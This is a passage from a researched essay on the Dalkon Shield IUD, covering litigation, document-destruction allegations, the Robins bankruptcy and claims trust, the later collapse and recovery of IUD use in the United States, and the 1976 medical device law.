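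Richards (1989), in *The Wages of Sin*, found the same division when he compared Tetuan's case with punitive awards over a valve on an anaesthesia machine and an inflatable breast prosthesis. The courts had doubts about all three original designs, but they called the manufacturers reckless for ignoring complaints and continuing to sell the products unchanged.

### The documents that Tuttle said Robins burned

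Palmer's jury reached its verdict without hearing that Robins might have destroyed evidence. That allegation came from Roger Tuttle, the staff lawyer who had handled the Shield lawsuits.

In August 1974 the company's president, W. L. Zimmer, asked 15 officers and employees to hand over everything they had on the Shield's string, and mentioned wicking in particular. Tuttle testified that in February 1975 the chief counsel, William Forrest, ordered him to find and destroy documents on the subject, saying he had discussed this with Zimmer. Tuttle passed on the order. Employees told him they had put hundreds of documents into a furnace, though he did not see it himself. He secretly kept copies of some of the documents.

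Robins denied this, and Tuttle's testimony is the only direct evidence of the burning that Allegrucci cites. Allegrucci's own dates do not support his description of the burning as the company's reaction to the first Shield verdict, in which a Kansas jury awarded $75,000 in punitive damages. The jury decided on 1 March, and Tuttle dated the order to 2 or 3 February. Tuttle gave a more plausible motive, which was that Forrest was angry that Frederick Clark's 1970 memo on the Shield's pregnancy rate had come out in the Kansas case and did not want that to happen again.

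Robins did well in the early lawsuits, according to Gibson in *Case Studies of Mass Tort Limited Fund Class Action Settlements*, a report for the research agency of the federal courts. Even if the company did burn the papers, enough damaging documents emerged that juries began to favour the women. Allegrucci then cited the alleged burning as one reason to uphold Tetuan's punitive award.

### Judge Lord's reprimand

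In February 1984 Miles Lord, the federal judge in Minnesota who urged Robins to recall the Shield, was overseeing about 23 lawsuits over the device. When the company settled seven of them for $4.6 million, he made three executives sign the agreement and then reprimanded them in court. Hicks quotes part of the reprimand in *Surviving the Dalkon Shield IUD*. Lord said he could think of only two reasons why they had not recalled the Shield: a recall would hurt the balance sheet, and it would alert injured women that the company might owe them money. He called this "corporate irresponsibility at its meanest".

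Robins objected that Lord had condemned the three men without a trial. The cases had settled, so nobody had proved the allegations in his court, and the executives never had a proper chance to answer them. A federal appeals court agreed that Lord had treated them unfairly and struck the reprimand from the record in November 1984. The following month a judicial panel dismissed a misconduct complaint against him. The procedural objection was strong because other women's claims were still before Lord, and Robins was entitled to a judge who had not made up his mind. But it did not address Lord's question about the recall, which the company had finally begun in October.

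### Whether a recall confesses liability

Tuttle had warned in 1974 that taking the Shield off the market would be a "confession of liability". American law gives companies some protection against this. Courts had long refused to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of fault, because doing so would discourage repairs. Congress wrote this principle into Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975. Under the rule, a claimant cannot use a safety measure taken after her injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. If Robins had recalled the Shield in June 1974, a woman injured in 1973 could not have used the recall in federal court to prove that the company had been careless.

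The rule has exceptions. A claimant may use the later measure to contradict a witness, or to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes it. If Robins had changed the string and then told a jury that no safer string was possible, the claimant's lawyer could have brought up the new one. The rule also does not cover measures taken before the claimant's injury, so a woman who fell ill in 1976 could have pointed to a recall in 1974. State courts have their own versions. Until 1997 the federal rule did not mention product defects, and courts disagreed about whether it applied to claims that did not allege carelessness. Tuttle's worry was therefore reasonable in 1974, though he overstated it.

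Many federal courts admit a company's internal investigation of an accident as evidence, even when they exclude the repair that followed. Some also admit safety measures that a government ordered, which gives a company a reason to act before a regulator orders it to. Since claimants' lawyers can also use a company's test results, Richards advised manufacturers to record at the time how they had dealt with each problem. He warned that a jury won't believe an explanation written after the lawsuit begins.

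In Tetuan's state court trial, the jury knew about the 1984 recall, but the judge told them not to treat it as proof that Robins should have acted earlier unless other evidence showed that the company already knew enough to do so. Tetuan's lawyers had that evidence in the company's memos.

Lord also described how injured women learn from a recall whom to sue, and no rule of evidence could protect Robins from that. By the summer of 1985, less than a year after the recall began, Robins was settling eight cases a day and receiving new ones at twice that rate. A company that considers only the next few years may save money by staying quiet.

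Over a longer period, the delay did harm. At the end of July 1979, after the Palmer verdict, Robins called the award "an aberration" and issued no warning. Tetuan's symptoms began less than two months later, and Allegrucci thought it entirely possible that a prompt recall would have spared her. Tetuan's experts cited a 1983 study that put Shield users' risk of pelvic inflammatory disease at eight times that of women without an IUD, rising over time to 15.6 times, while the risk from other IUDs fell. Robins cited studies, some of which it had helped fund, that found no such link. If the 1983 figures are even roughly right, each year of delay was more dangerous than the one before.

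Robins faced 286 lawsuits in the autumn of 1975. By the summer of 1985, it and its insurer, Aetna, had paid $530 million to resolve about 9,000 cases, or roughly $59,000 each. At that average, the first 286 would have cost about $17 million. A recall in 1974 would not have kept the total that low, because many of the later claimants had already fallen ill. These figures don't separate injuries that came before the suspension from those that came after it, so nobody can say how much a prompt recall would have saved.

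Punitive awards rose from $75,000 in 1975 to $7.5 million for Tetuan, although another jury in 1985 awarded just $5. These awards attracted the most attention, but about 97% of the $368 million that Robins reported paying on Shield claims was compensation. The number of injured women was therefore a much greater threat to the company than punitive awards.

A prompt recall does not guarantee a smaller punitive award. In 1985 a federal judge in Kansas cut a $10 million award against the tampon maker Playtex to $1.35 million because the company had recalled its product at once. Allegrucci contrasted Playtex's recall with Robins's behaviour. An appeals court later restored the full $10 million.

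### The bankruptcy of 1985

Robins filed for bankruptcy in Richmond, Virginia, on 21 August 1985, under Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it negotiates a plan to pay its creditors. The filing automatically halted every lawsuit against Robins.

A company does not have to be insolvent to use Chapter 11, and Robins was not. Its net worth in 1983 was $355 million. But it had almost 6,000 claims pending and cash-flow problems, and it would soon have to hand over more sensitive documents. Allegrucci cited a legal analysis that concluded the company's main aim was to force all the claimants into one court.

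Robert Merhige, the federal judge in charge, kept tight control of the case. Some claimants tried to have him removed because he knew the company's president personally, but they failed. He dissolved a 38-member committee of claimants' lawyers, and a five-person committee took its place. He also approved a $15 million emergency fund for women who risked permanent infertility without prompt treatment. An appeals court blocked the fund because bankruptcy law did not allow paying one group of unsecured creditors before the others.

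Nobody would buy Robins without knowing how much it owed, so Merhige had to estimate the total value of the claims. Researchers spent 14 months and $5 million comparing a sample of 6,000 claimants with the cases Robins had already resolved. At a hearing in November 1987, each side's expert gave an estimate that favored that side. Robins proposed $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, which might have let it survive as an independent company. The claimants proposed $4.2 billion to $7 billion, which would have made them the owners of Robins. Aetna's expert estimated $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion.

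Merhige set the fund at $2.475 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *$2.47-Billion Dalkon Shield Fund Ordered*, he took two minutes to announce the figure and never explained how he had reached it. A bankruptcy lawyer told the newspaper that the judge had not wanted a number high enough to scare off a buyer.

American Home Products, a large drug company, then agreed to buy Robins for about $3.2 billion. Roughly $2.3 billion of this went to a trust for the claimants. Robins's shareholders received stock worth $916 million by the time the sale closed in December 1989, of which the Robins family's share was $385 million. Creditors are normally paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy, so the shareholders' payment depended on Merhige's estimate. Even at the claimants' lowest figure, the debts would have exceeded the purchase price and left the shareholders with nothing.

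The plan also protected people and companies that had not filed for bankruptcy. Members of the Robins family contributed $10 million, and claimants lost the right to sue the company's directors and lawyers, their own doctors and, with some exceptions, Aetna. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in the case of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, that a bankruptcy court cannot impose such releases on claimants who do not consent. The Court did not decide whether a plan could impose them if it paid those claimants in full, as Merhige had found the Robins plan would.

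About 140,000 claimants voted on the plan, and Gibson reports that more than 94% of them approved it. A company lawyer put the figure at 98% in the Los Angeles Times' *$2.5-Billion Trust Approved to Handle Dalkon Shield Suits*. Neither figure is strong evidence that the most badly injured women supported the plan, because Merhige valued every claim at one dollar for the vote, so a woman who had lost her womb counted the same as one with a minor complaint. The 261-page explanation that claimants received did not estimate what any of them would be paid.

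### Why the claim counts differ

Some accounts put the number of claimants at about 200,000 and others at more than 327,000. Both figures are correct because they count claimants at different stages of the process.

Merhige set a deadline of 30 April 1986 for anyone with a claim to send in a postcard. Robins expected 25,000 to 50,000 replies. More than 300,000 arrived, and Hicks gives a total of over 327,000. The court then sent each person a two-page questionnaire about her injuries and rejected more than 100,000 claims from people who did not return it, even after a second notice. That left about 195,000 claims by Gibson's count and 197,000 by Hicks's. Neither total measures serious injuries, which observers in 1987 estimated at 30,000 to 50,000.

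The totals also depend on who heard about the deadline. Robins spent about $4.5 million on publicity, including television announcements and advertisements in 233 American newspapers. It had announced a campaign in 91 countries, but Gibson found that outside the United States it bought no advertising and relied on press conferences, press releases and public service announcements. About 10% of American users filed claims, compared with 3.3% in Canada, 1% in England and 0.0009% in Mexico. The appeals court suggested that foreign women might be "not as litigious as Americans". That could explain some of the gap between the United States and Canada, but it is unlikely to explain the far lower rate in Mexico.

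### What the trust paid

Claimants chose how much evidence to submit. The Los Angeles Times' *$2.4-Billion Dalkon Shield Payout Options Disclosed* (1990) described the terms, and Gibson later reported how many claimants chose each of the three main options.

| Option | Evidence | Payment | Claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sworn statement, with no medical records | $725 | More than 132,000 |
| 2 | Records of Shield use and of a listed injury, without proof that the Shield caused it | $850 to $5,500 | Fewer than 18,000 |
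| 3 | Full medical records, including evidence of the cause | An individual offer, with a right to arbitration or trial | About 49,000 |

A fourth option let a woman wait until she had better evidence. Husbands and other relatives could claim $300 under the first.

The amounts under Option 2 angered many women. The trust paid $5,500 for a hysterectomy, $3,900 for infertility without surgery, and $1,250 for pelvic inflammatory disease. A woman with several injuries received money only for the worst. At a meeting in Los Angeles, one woman who had had ten operations called the $5,500 "peanuts". Some claimants could not use Option 3 because their clinics had closed or destroyed their records, which particularly affected poorer women who had gone to public clinics.

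Under Option 3 the trust made one offer, did not explain it and refused to negotiate (Peterson, *Giving Away Money*, 1990). A woman could reject the offer and go to court, but if a jury awarded her more, she could not collect the extra until the trust had paid everyone else. The trust argued that negotiating would push payments above what claimants in similar cases had received before the bankruptcy and might leave too little for later claimants. It also feared that lawyers would tailor their claims to its formula if they knew it. Many claimants' lawyers accepted the offers because, when the evidence was good, the offers matched earlier settlements.

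Peterson compared this with the trust for people injured by the asbestos company Johns-Manville. That trust made it easy to go to trial, so claimants could get paid sooner by suing, and legal costs used up money meant for victims. In 1990 it announced that it would pay only 40% of each settlement at first, and a judge then suspended all its payments. Restricting lawsuits therefore did protect the women who were last in line to be paid by the Dalkon Shield trust.

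The Shield trust finished its work around the end of 1998, about nine years early, and paid out more than $2.76 billion. Administration used 6% of the fund, although planners had expected 15%. About 40,000 of the people who chose Option 3 accepted the first offer. Fewer than 100 had gone to trial or arbitration by September 1997, and those who did received an average of $53,585. The trust had enough left to pay more than 33,000 late claims in full. It could also give Option 2 and 3 claimants a second payment, expected to match their first, in place of the punitive damages that the plan had ruled out.

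The surplus is weak evidence that Merhige's estimate was right, because the trust itself decided what most of the claims were worth. A later bankruptcy court suggested that the estimate had proved accurate through either luck or careful engineering. The largest group of claimants, the 132,000 people who chose Option 1, received none of the surplus. They were paid at most $96 million between them, about 3.5% of everything the trust paid. Some may have had little or no injury, but others may have been badly hurt and either unable to find their records or too tired of waiting to go through a full review.

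Gibson judged the outcome good on balance but the process flawed. That seems fair for the typical claimant, who got some money without having to prove her case in court. It is less convincing for women with injuries like Tetuan's, who lost any chance of punitive damages and sometimes waited up to 13 years after the bankruptcy filing to be paid.

Hicks, a former Shield user who founded a network for other claimants, complained that the process had silenced them. She argued that the company, the court and then the trust had controlled what women could find out, and that each woman dealt privately with experts and did not learn how many others had had the same experience. Hicks was a party to the dispute and wrote before the trust had distributed its surplus, but her evidence about the publicity campaign is hard to dismiss. In April 1989, three years after the deadline for claims, a supermarket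 tabloid printed her network's telephone number and more than 500 women called. Most said they had never read anything about the Shield's dangers. In July 1992 the network heard from a woman whose X-ray had just shown that she was still wearing her Shield, years after she had been told it had fallen out.

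## How distrust spread to every intrauterine device

About 2.2 million American women were still using an IUD eight years after Robins stopped selling the Shield, but only 700,000 were by 1988. Kerger, Bernal and colleagues (2016), in *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs*, used these counts and a series of national surveys to argue that women abandoned IUDs as a category because of one device. The surveys support that argument, but they also show that the spillover came late. Lawsuits and other manufacturers' decisions probably did more to cause it than the first news about the Shield.

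### Most of the fall came after 1982

In the newest national figures, 8.1% of all women and girls aged 15–49 had an IUD and 54.3% were using some form of contraception, so about 15% of contraceptive users had an IUD (Daniels and Abma, 2025, *Current Contraceptive Status Among Females Ages 15–49*). Kerger and colleagues collected the earlier figures.

| Year | IUD users as a share of contraceptive users | Women surveyed |
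|---|---|---|
| 1970 | About 10% | Uncertain |
| 1976 | 9.3% | Married, aged 15 to 44 |
| 1982 | 7.1% | All, aged 15 to 44 |
| 1988 | 2% | All, aged 15 to 44 |
| 1995 | 0.8% | All, aged 15 to 44 |
| 2002 | 2% | All, aged 15 to 44 |
| 2006–2008 | 5.5% | All, aged 15 to 44 |
| 2022–2023 | About 15% | All, aged 15 to 49 |

The 1970 figure is rough, because Kerger and colleagues took it from review articles and cite different ones for it in different places. The often-quoted figure of fewer than 1% for 2002 probably comes from the 1995 survey, because the 2002 survey found 2%. The change from surveying married women to surveying all women also makes the early trend less clear. If unmarried women used IUDs less than married women did, that change accounts for part of the drop between 1976 and 1982.

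Even if the figures are taken at face value, about three quarters of the fall in IUD use between 1976 and 1995 came after 1982. Mosher and Westoff found that the IUD's share among married couples was about the same in 1976 as in 1973. Interviewers had finished the 1973 survey by February 1974, three months before Robins first wrote to doctors about septic abortions, so the two surveys were done before and after the suspension.

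These percentages count every woman who has an IUD, including those who got one years earlier, so they change slowly when women stop choosing it. But if women had turned away from IUDs in general in 1974, the drop would have been visible by 1976. In data that the FDA's advisers published in 1968, about 30% of users had given up their IUD within two years. If hardly anyone had received a new one after the suspension, the IUD's share should have dropped by a fifth or more. Women must have kept choosing IUDs, and with the Shield off the market they were choosing other brands.

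### Why women stopped using IUDs in the 1980s

The Shield's defect alone can't explain this timing. Newspapers had reported the deaths in 1974, and the string was still the same in 1984.

Kerger and colleagues place the steep fall in IUD use after 1983, when federal officials advised women who still had a Shield to have it removed. The advice appeared in the CDC's *Elevated Risk of Pelvic Inflammatory Disease among Women Using the Dalkon Shield*, which also said that officials recommended no change in the use of other IUDs. If the notice did reduce the use of other IUDs, that was probably because people heard only that an IUD caused infections.

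The 1984 recall directly caused only a small part of the fall in IUD use. The number of IUD users fell by about 1.5 million between 1982 and 1988, but only 4,437 women had filed claims for removals by the end of March 1985. Even ten times as many removals would account for only 3% of the fall. However, the advertising campaign reached far more women than those who had removals, and some of them may have become worried about other IUDs.

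Researchers also reported in the 1980s that infertile women were more likely to have used an IUD. The finding applied to IUDs in general, so it gave women who wanted children a good reason to choose another contraceptive. The studies had a weakness that few patients could have known about. A woman who has used an IUD may suspect it when she fails to conceive, and see a doctor sooner than other women. Former IUD users would then be over-represented among women diagnosed with infertility, even if the device had done them no harm.

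The other manufacturers then withdrew their IUDs from the American market, and by 1986 the only one left was Progestasert, which released a hormone. The companies acted voluntarily and for economic reasons, including the shortage of liability insurance. A company earning modest profits from a different IUD could reasonably fear lawsuits on the scale that had bankrupted Robins.

How much these withdrawals contributed to the fall depends on how long women kept the IUDs they already had. If 30% of users stopped using theirs within two years, as in the 1968 data, two years without new supplies would have reduced 2.2 million users to about 1.5 million by 1988. But by then researchers recommended replacing plastic devices about every three years. If every user had followed that schedule, two thirds of the devices would have come due for replacement in those two years, leaving about 730,000 users.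 That is close to the actual figure of 700,000, but not every woman followed a schedule; Loretta Tetuan had worn her Shield for eight years when she fell ill. The number of users had therefore probably begun to fall before the manufacturers left, though the withdrawals could still account for much of the decline.

They can't explain why the IUD's share of contraceptive users fell further, from 2% to 0.8% in 1995, after a new copper IUD, ParaGard, went on sale in 1988. Women could get a modern IUD again, but few doctors offered one and few patients asked for one.

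Lawsuits are the best single explanation because they affected several of the other causes. They kept the Shield in the news for a decade after Robins stopped selling it, raised the cost of insurance and frightened doctors. But this is an inference from timing, because no national survey took place between 1982 and 1988, when all of these things happened at once.

### How dangerous the other IUDs were

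Women would have been right to abandon other IUDs if those had been as dangerous as the Shield. The main evidence on whether they were comes from the Women's Health Study, which ran in eight American health centres from 1976 to 1978. It was the first study large enough to compare the risks of individual IUDs.

Researchers interviewed 622 women who were in hospital with a first episode of pelvic inflammatory disease (PID) and 2,369 women who were in hospital for other reasons and had never had it. They compared how common each IUD was in the two groups. A case-control study like this can estimate how much more likely Shield users were to fall ill than other women, but not what proportion of Shield users fell ill. The CDC published these estimates, in which a relative risk of 1 means the same risk as a woman using no contraception.

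| Device | Relative risk of PID | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dalkon Shield | 8.3 | 4.7 to 14.5 |
| Progestasert | 2.2 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| Copper-7 | 1.9 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| Saf-T-Coil | 1.3 | 0.5 to 2.9 |
| Lippes Loop | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.8 |

The lowest plausible figure for the Shield is higher than the highest for any other device except Progestasert. Few women in the study had a Shield, but they accounted for almost 20% of the extra pelvic inflammatory disease among IUD users.

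For the other IUDs, most of the extra risk came in the first four months after insertion. It was highest in the first month, at 3.8 times the risk of a woman using no contraception, probably because insertion can carry bacteria into the womb. The Shield users had passed that stage, since Robins had suspended American sales in mid-1974 and nearly all of them had worn the device for at least a year and a half. Comparing only long-term users would probably have made the Shield look even worse against the other IUDs.

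These risks had little to do with which IUDs stayed on the American market. The Lippes Loop, whose users may have had no extra risk, was gone by 1986. The only IUD left was Progestasert, which had the highest estimated risk after the Shield. Its range overlaps with the Loop's, so it may not have been riskier, but the estimates give no reason to think that companies withdrew the dangerous IUDs and kept the safe one.

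### The dispute over the Women's Health Study

In 1991 the biostatistician Richard Kronmal and two colleagues reanalysed the study's data and found no increased risk of PID among IUD users. They accused the original researchers of "an almost complete disregard for epidemiological principles", as reported in the Roanoke Times' *QUESTIONED IUD-DANGER STUDY DEFENDED* (1991). Kronmal had consulted for Robins about ten years earlier. Ronald Burkman, one of the original researchers, called the reanalysis "replete with factual error, misrepresentation and overstatement". He said his team had known about the problems Kronmal raised and had broken no research standards.

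During the dispute, the claims trust was making offers to 86,000 claimants, and its head thought the reanalysis could lower some awards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dalkon Shield Report May Affect Awards*.

Part of the disagreement was about which women IUD users should be compared with. *Reconsidering the IUD* (1992), a commentary on the reanalysis, explains that the pill protects against PID. If the pill halved a woman's risk, a harmless IUD would look twice as dangerous as the pill. It therefore favours comparing IUD users with women who used no contraception, as the analysis behind the figure of 8.3 did. Kronmal compared them with all other women, including pill users. That should have made IUDs look worse, if anything, so his lower estimate must have come from something else.

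A likely source is his decision to include women who had had PID before. These women are more likely to get it again, and careful doctors avoid giving them IUDs. Including them raises the infection rate among women without IUDs, which makes the devices look safer. In Burkman's first analysis in 1981, excluding these women raised the estimate for all IUDs together from 1.6 to 2.1.

Kronmal also argued that the way the study selected patients exaggerated the Shield's risk. Shield users might have waited longer to see a doctor and so been more likely to end up in hospital. Doctors who had heard about the device might have diagnosed PID more readily in women wearing one, and women with a Shield might have been more likely to know its name. These biases are all possible, but the commentary puts the risk for other IUDs at 1.6. For bias alone to raise the Shield's figure to 8.3, a sick Shield user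 would have had to be about five times as likely to enter the study as an equally sick user of another IUD. The commentary rejects this as unrealistic, which seems right.

*Was the Dalkon Shield a safe and effective intrauterine device?* (1992) defended the device more broadly. It compared 16 case-control studies and two cohort studies, all of which found or suggested a higher risk of PID, with 71 clinical trials in which the Shield performed about as well as other IUDs. It concluded that "the indictment of the Dalkon Shield was a mistake". It also found that the clinician's skill mattered greatly, with removals for pain or bleeding ranging from 0.9% among the most experienced to 27% among the least.

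Clinical trials are better evidence than case-control studies when researchers randomly assign women to devices, but the review did not require random assignment. It accepted any trial that had at least 50 women, lasted at least six months and reported rates of pregnancy, expulsion and removal. Only some of these trials examined PID. A six-month trial would also miss much of the danger if the string's sheath decayed over several years, as the evidence in Tetuan's court case suggested. Results from expert clinicians are also weak evidence about a product that Robins sold to general practitioners.

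The Shield was very probably more dangerous than other IUDs, though nobody can say with confidence whether it was three times or eight times as dangerous. Other IUDs carried a small risk, mostly from insertion. By 1991 this was no longer controversial among specialists. Leon Speroff, an obstetrician in Oregon, told reporters that the new analysis made no medical difference, because careful screening and sterile technique brought the risk from current IUDs to "essentially zero".

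### Robins's defence made other IUDs look worse

Avoiding all IUDs was reasonable for much of this period. Early researchers often compared IUD users with pill users, took too little account of sexual behaviour and diagnosed PID too readily in women with an IUD. Their results suggested that all IUDs were dangerous. The CDC did not publish risks for individual devices until 1983, nine years after the suspension.

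Robins could have helped distinguish the Shield from other IUDs much earlier. It knew that the Shield's string drew up fluid and that other IUDs had a single solid thread. If it had published this in 1974, doctors would have had a specific reason to remove Shields and to trust other brands. Instead, the company maintained that the Shield was no worse than any other IUD, even while recalling it.

The claim that the Shield was no more dangerous than other IUDs helped Robins in court, where it wanted to show that the device's string had not caused an injury. But a doctor who believed the claim and also saw Shield users falling ill would conclude that all IUDs were dangerous. If an AI developer's own training methods caused a failure and it responded that every model makes mistakes, it would create the same problem for its competitors.

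### How the distrust lasted

Kerger and colleagues report that the share of American women with a favourable opinion of IUDs fell from about 40% in 1972 to 20% in 1985, and later to 16%. They date the 16% figure to 1994 and add that only 21% of women associated the word "safe" with IUDs in 1996, but both figures probably come from a 1991 survey. Another 32% of the women in that survey knew little or nothing about the device, so the low rating reflects ignorance as well as fear.

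Just over half of the women surveyed in 1991 got their information about IUDs from a doctor or a doctor's office. Nearly a quarter relied mainly on magazines, books, advertising or educational television, and 19% on friends and relatives. New medical research could reach most of these women only if their doctors believed and acted on it.

In the late 1980s, 40% of the gynaecologists and family doctors surveyed in San Diego County were not recommending the copper IUD to any patient, and they gave legal liability as the main reason. About ten years later, a national survey of gynaecologists found that 95% thought copper IUDs were safe. Yet a fifth of them had not inserted one in the past year, and most of the others had inserted ten or fewer. Those who feared lawsuits or believed that IUDs caused pelvic inflammatory disease inserted fewer. Only half of the gynaecologists replied, and they may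 have been the ones who liked IUDs most.

As demand for IUDs fell, few medical trainees learned to insert them, and women who wanted one then had trouble finding a doctor who could do it. This may have been the Shield's most lasting effect, because a doctor can change her mind about a device after reading one good study, but she needs to practise on patients to learn to insert it well.

Old rules about who should have an IUD also persisted. In 2008, only 46% of 1,246 clinicians in California's family planning programme thought IUDs were suitable for women who had never had a child, according to Relias Media's *Intrauterine method use is moving upward*. The World Health Organization advised that the benefits generally outweighed the risks for these women.

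Some obstacles to IUD use had little to do with distrust. The first visit for an IUD cost about $207, compared with $38 for the pill, which discouraged women whose insurance did not cover it. Over ten years, however, the pills themselves cost about $2,520, compared with $184 for a copper IUD. A company that made both would therefore lose money if its customers switched to the IUD, so it had little reason to advertise it.

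Female doctors used IUDs at two to five times the rate of other women of similar age and income. They were better informed than most patients and did not need advertising to learn about the devices.

### Why Europe was different

IUD use stayed high in much of Europe. In a study of Italy, Spain, Poland, Germany and Denmark, IUDs accounted for between 9% and 24% of contraceptive use, and in Norway the share reached 27%. In Mexico, 21% of contraceptive users had an IUD.

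European doctors could read the same medical journals as American doctors, and one of the most influential studies linking IUDs with pelvic inflammatory disease was British. If medical research had been the main reason IUD use collapsed in the United States, use should have fallen sharply in Europe too. Kerger and colleagues blame the American legal system and the publicity it generates, which fits the differences in legal procedure that Sylvia Law described.

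Europe is an imperfect comparison, however. Robins distributed fewer Shields in all its foreign markets combined than in the United States, so fewer European women had worn one or knew someone who had. European women also had more types of IUD to choose from, and national health systems often simplified the choice. The contrast shows that a country could keep using IUDs after the Shield, but not how much of the fall in American use came from lawsuits alone.

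### The American recovery

IUD use began to rise again after 1995, and about twenty years later almost 12% of contraceptive users had an IUD, according to Relias Media's *After Decades of Highs and Lows, IUDs Once Again Rising in Popularity*. By 2022–2023, about 6 million women had one, nearly three times as many as in 1982.

An important change came in January 2001, when a new hormonal IUD, Mirena, went on sale in the United States. Its manufacturer had a reason to promote it, and thousands of clinicians were trained to insert it. Mirena also reduces menstrual bleeding, so gynaecologists could suggest it to patients with heavy periods who had not come in for contraception. Relias Media's *Dramatic upswing reported in use of intrauterine devices* advised clinicians to describe the IUD as "reversible sterilization", and listed other uses such as emergency contraception and the treatment of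 endometriosis. Regulators also approved the copper IUD for women aged 16 and over who had no children.

Meanwhile, the doctors who remembered inserting Shields were retiring, and most younger women had never heard of the device. Kerger and colleagues think this turnover was probably the main reason for the recovery, though its effect is hard to separate from Mirena's because the two coincided. But the copper IUD had already been on sale for seven years when IUD use reached its lowest point, so a safer product alone was not enough. Women also needed doctors who had learned to insert it and a company willing to pay for the training.

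The recovery may now have levelled off. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Current contraceptive status in women aged 15-49 in the United States* reported that 10.4% of all women aged 15 to 49 used an IUD or a contraceptive implant in 2017–2019. In 2022–2023 the figure was 10.5%. Over the same period, the share of women reporting any contraception fell from 65.3% to 54.3%, so the IUD's share of contraceptive users would rise even if no more women had one. Daniels and Abma advise caution in comparing the two surveys, because the later one used new methods and had a lower response rate.

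### Breast implants and Tysabri

Kerger and colleagues believe that patients often give up a medical product more from fear than from actual injury. They had a professional interest in this argument. All four worked for scientific consulting firms, three of them for Cardno ChemRisk, which had provided litigation support to DePuy, a maker of hip implants. They disclosed that DePuy had paid for a small part of the work and that one of them, Dennis Paustenbach, had testified for the company in lawsuits over its implants. They also expected lawyers to use the article in litigation. DePuy did not review it before publication.

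These interests matter most for Kerger and colleagues' account of metal-on-metal hip implants, which DePuy recalled in 2010. They attribute the falling use of every brand to stigma that spread from a few recalled products. But their own figures show that the proportion of metal-on-metal implants needing replacement within three years had risen about fourfold, so surgeons had a medical reason to avoid the whole category. The interests are less of a concern for the IUD figures because most come from federal surveys. Kerger and colleagues chose their cases partly because plenty of data existed, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often one product's failure damages its whole category.

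Silicone breast implants are a clear example of fear exceeding the evidence. In 1990 a CBS programme linked the implants with autoimmune disease. In late 1991 the FDA restricted them, mainly to women having reconstruction after breast cancer, because manufacturers had not shown that they were safe. Surgeons removed about 12,000 implants in 1990 and about 38,000 in 1994. Several medical bodies later found no good evidence that the implants caused these diseases, and in 2011 the FDA concluded that they were reasonably safe.

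Kerger and colleagues report that removals rose from 9.2% to 58.5% of new implants. This exaggerates the change, because removals roughly tripled while the number of new implants halved. Some of the fear was justified. Early reports put the rupture rate at 4% to 6%, but a later study using scans found ruptures in about 70% of women without symptoms, most of whom had had their implants for more than 15 years.

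Women didn't give up on breast implants altogether. In one small study of 46 women who had theirs removed, 74% replaced them with saline implants, which also had a silicone shell. Patients worried about leaking gel could see saline as a different kind of product. Women worried about the Shield had no similar way to tell IUDs apart, and they could turn to the pill or sterilisation instead.

Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis, came back much faster. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Its manufacturer, Biogen, withdrew it in February 2005 after three patients developed a rare brain infection and one of them died. About 18,000 people had taken it by then. Biogen and the FDA examined patients from the clinical trials for signs of the infection, and in June 2006 the drug returned under a restricted programme that registered everyone who took it.

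The register and further research helped doctors work out who was in danger. The risk was about 1 in 1,000 for patients without antibodies to the virus that causes the infection, and about 11 in 1,000 for those who had the antibodies, had taken Tysabri for more than two years and had previously used drugs that suppress the immune system. Doctors could now test a patient and estimate her risk. Robins never had a register of Shield users, so it could not contact them directly or learn which of them were falling ill.

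Kerger and colleagues nevertheless see a lasting stigma, because Tysabri had fewer than 80,000 patients in 2010 and Biogen had predicted 100,000. This evidence is weak, since companies often overestimate sales and a patient who refuses a drug that can cause a fatal brain infection may be making a sensible decision. The number of patients had also grown more than fourfold since the withdrawal. Many of them had few other treatments that worked as well, which probably helped Tysabri recover in a way that IUDs did not, as women could easily use the pill instead. Doctors were more cautious about the drug than their patients were, possibly for fear of malpractice suits.

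## The 1976 device law and the duty to report injuries

President Gerald Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 on 28 May 1976, nine months after Robins gave up its plan to relaunch the Shield. The FDA could now demand evidence that a device was safe and effective before a company sold it. Congress also allowed the agency to make manufacturers report injuries, but the FDA's reporting rule took effect only in December 1984, two months after Robins began recalling the Shield.

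### Three classes of device

The Act sorts devices by how much control they need. Class I devices, such as incontinence pads, need only general rules on matters like labelling and manufacturing. Class II devices must also meet a performance standard. Class III devices are those that sustain life, are important in preventing harm to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk, and for which there is too little information to show that general rules or a performance standard would make them safe. Implants go into class III unless the FDA finds this unnecessary.

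A class III device needs FDA approval before sale. Experts weigh its probable benefits against its probable risks, normally using well-controlled studies. Hugh Davis's study of the Shield had no control group, so it would have been weak evidence for an application.

The Act also let a company avoid the approval process if its device was "substantially equivalent" to a type already on sale before the Act. The company had to notify the FDA under section 510(k) and could begin selling if the agency did not object within 90 days. James O'Reilly, who negotiated over the bill for the device industry as a junior lawyer at Procter & Gamble, recalled in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* (2019) that reviewers compared the new product with the old one and did not have to judge whether either was safe. Just before the law took effect, his company sent a few cases of hospital gowns and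 drapes from Memphis to a warehouse across the Mississippi state line so that these products would count as old devices.

The negotiators meant the shorter route to be temporary, but it became the usual way for many new devices to reach the market. In 1990 Congress ended automatic clearance and required the FDA to decide each case.

The Shield might have qualified for this route if someone had invented it in 1977. Other plastic IUDs were on sale before the Act, so the Shield's maker could have argued that it was equivalent to them. The FDA could have objected that the string was different, but its reviewers would have had to realise within 90 days that the difference mattered.

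Class III devices already on the market could stay there until the FDA called for applications, and the Act set no deadline for doing so. O'Reilly reports that only ten of 1,200 class III devices received close scrutiny between 1976 and 1990. He blames a shortage of money and staff, though he concedes that the industry's negotiators wanted to avoid anything as slow as drug approval.

### The power to order a warning

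Section 518 of the Act let the FDA order a notice to doctors and, in most cases, to patients if a device posed "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health". The Shield had made the need to notify patients obvious. In 1974 Robins had written only to doctors, and Loretta Tetuan did not know which brand of IUD she was wearing.

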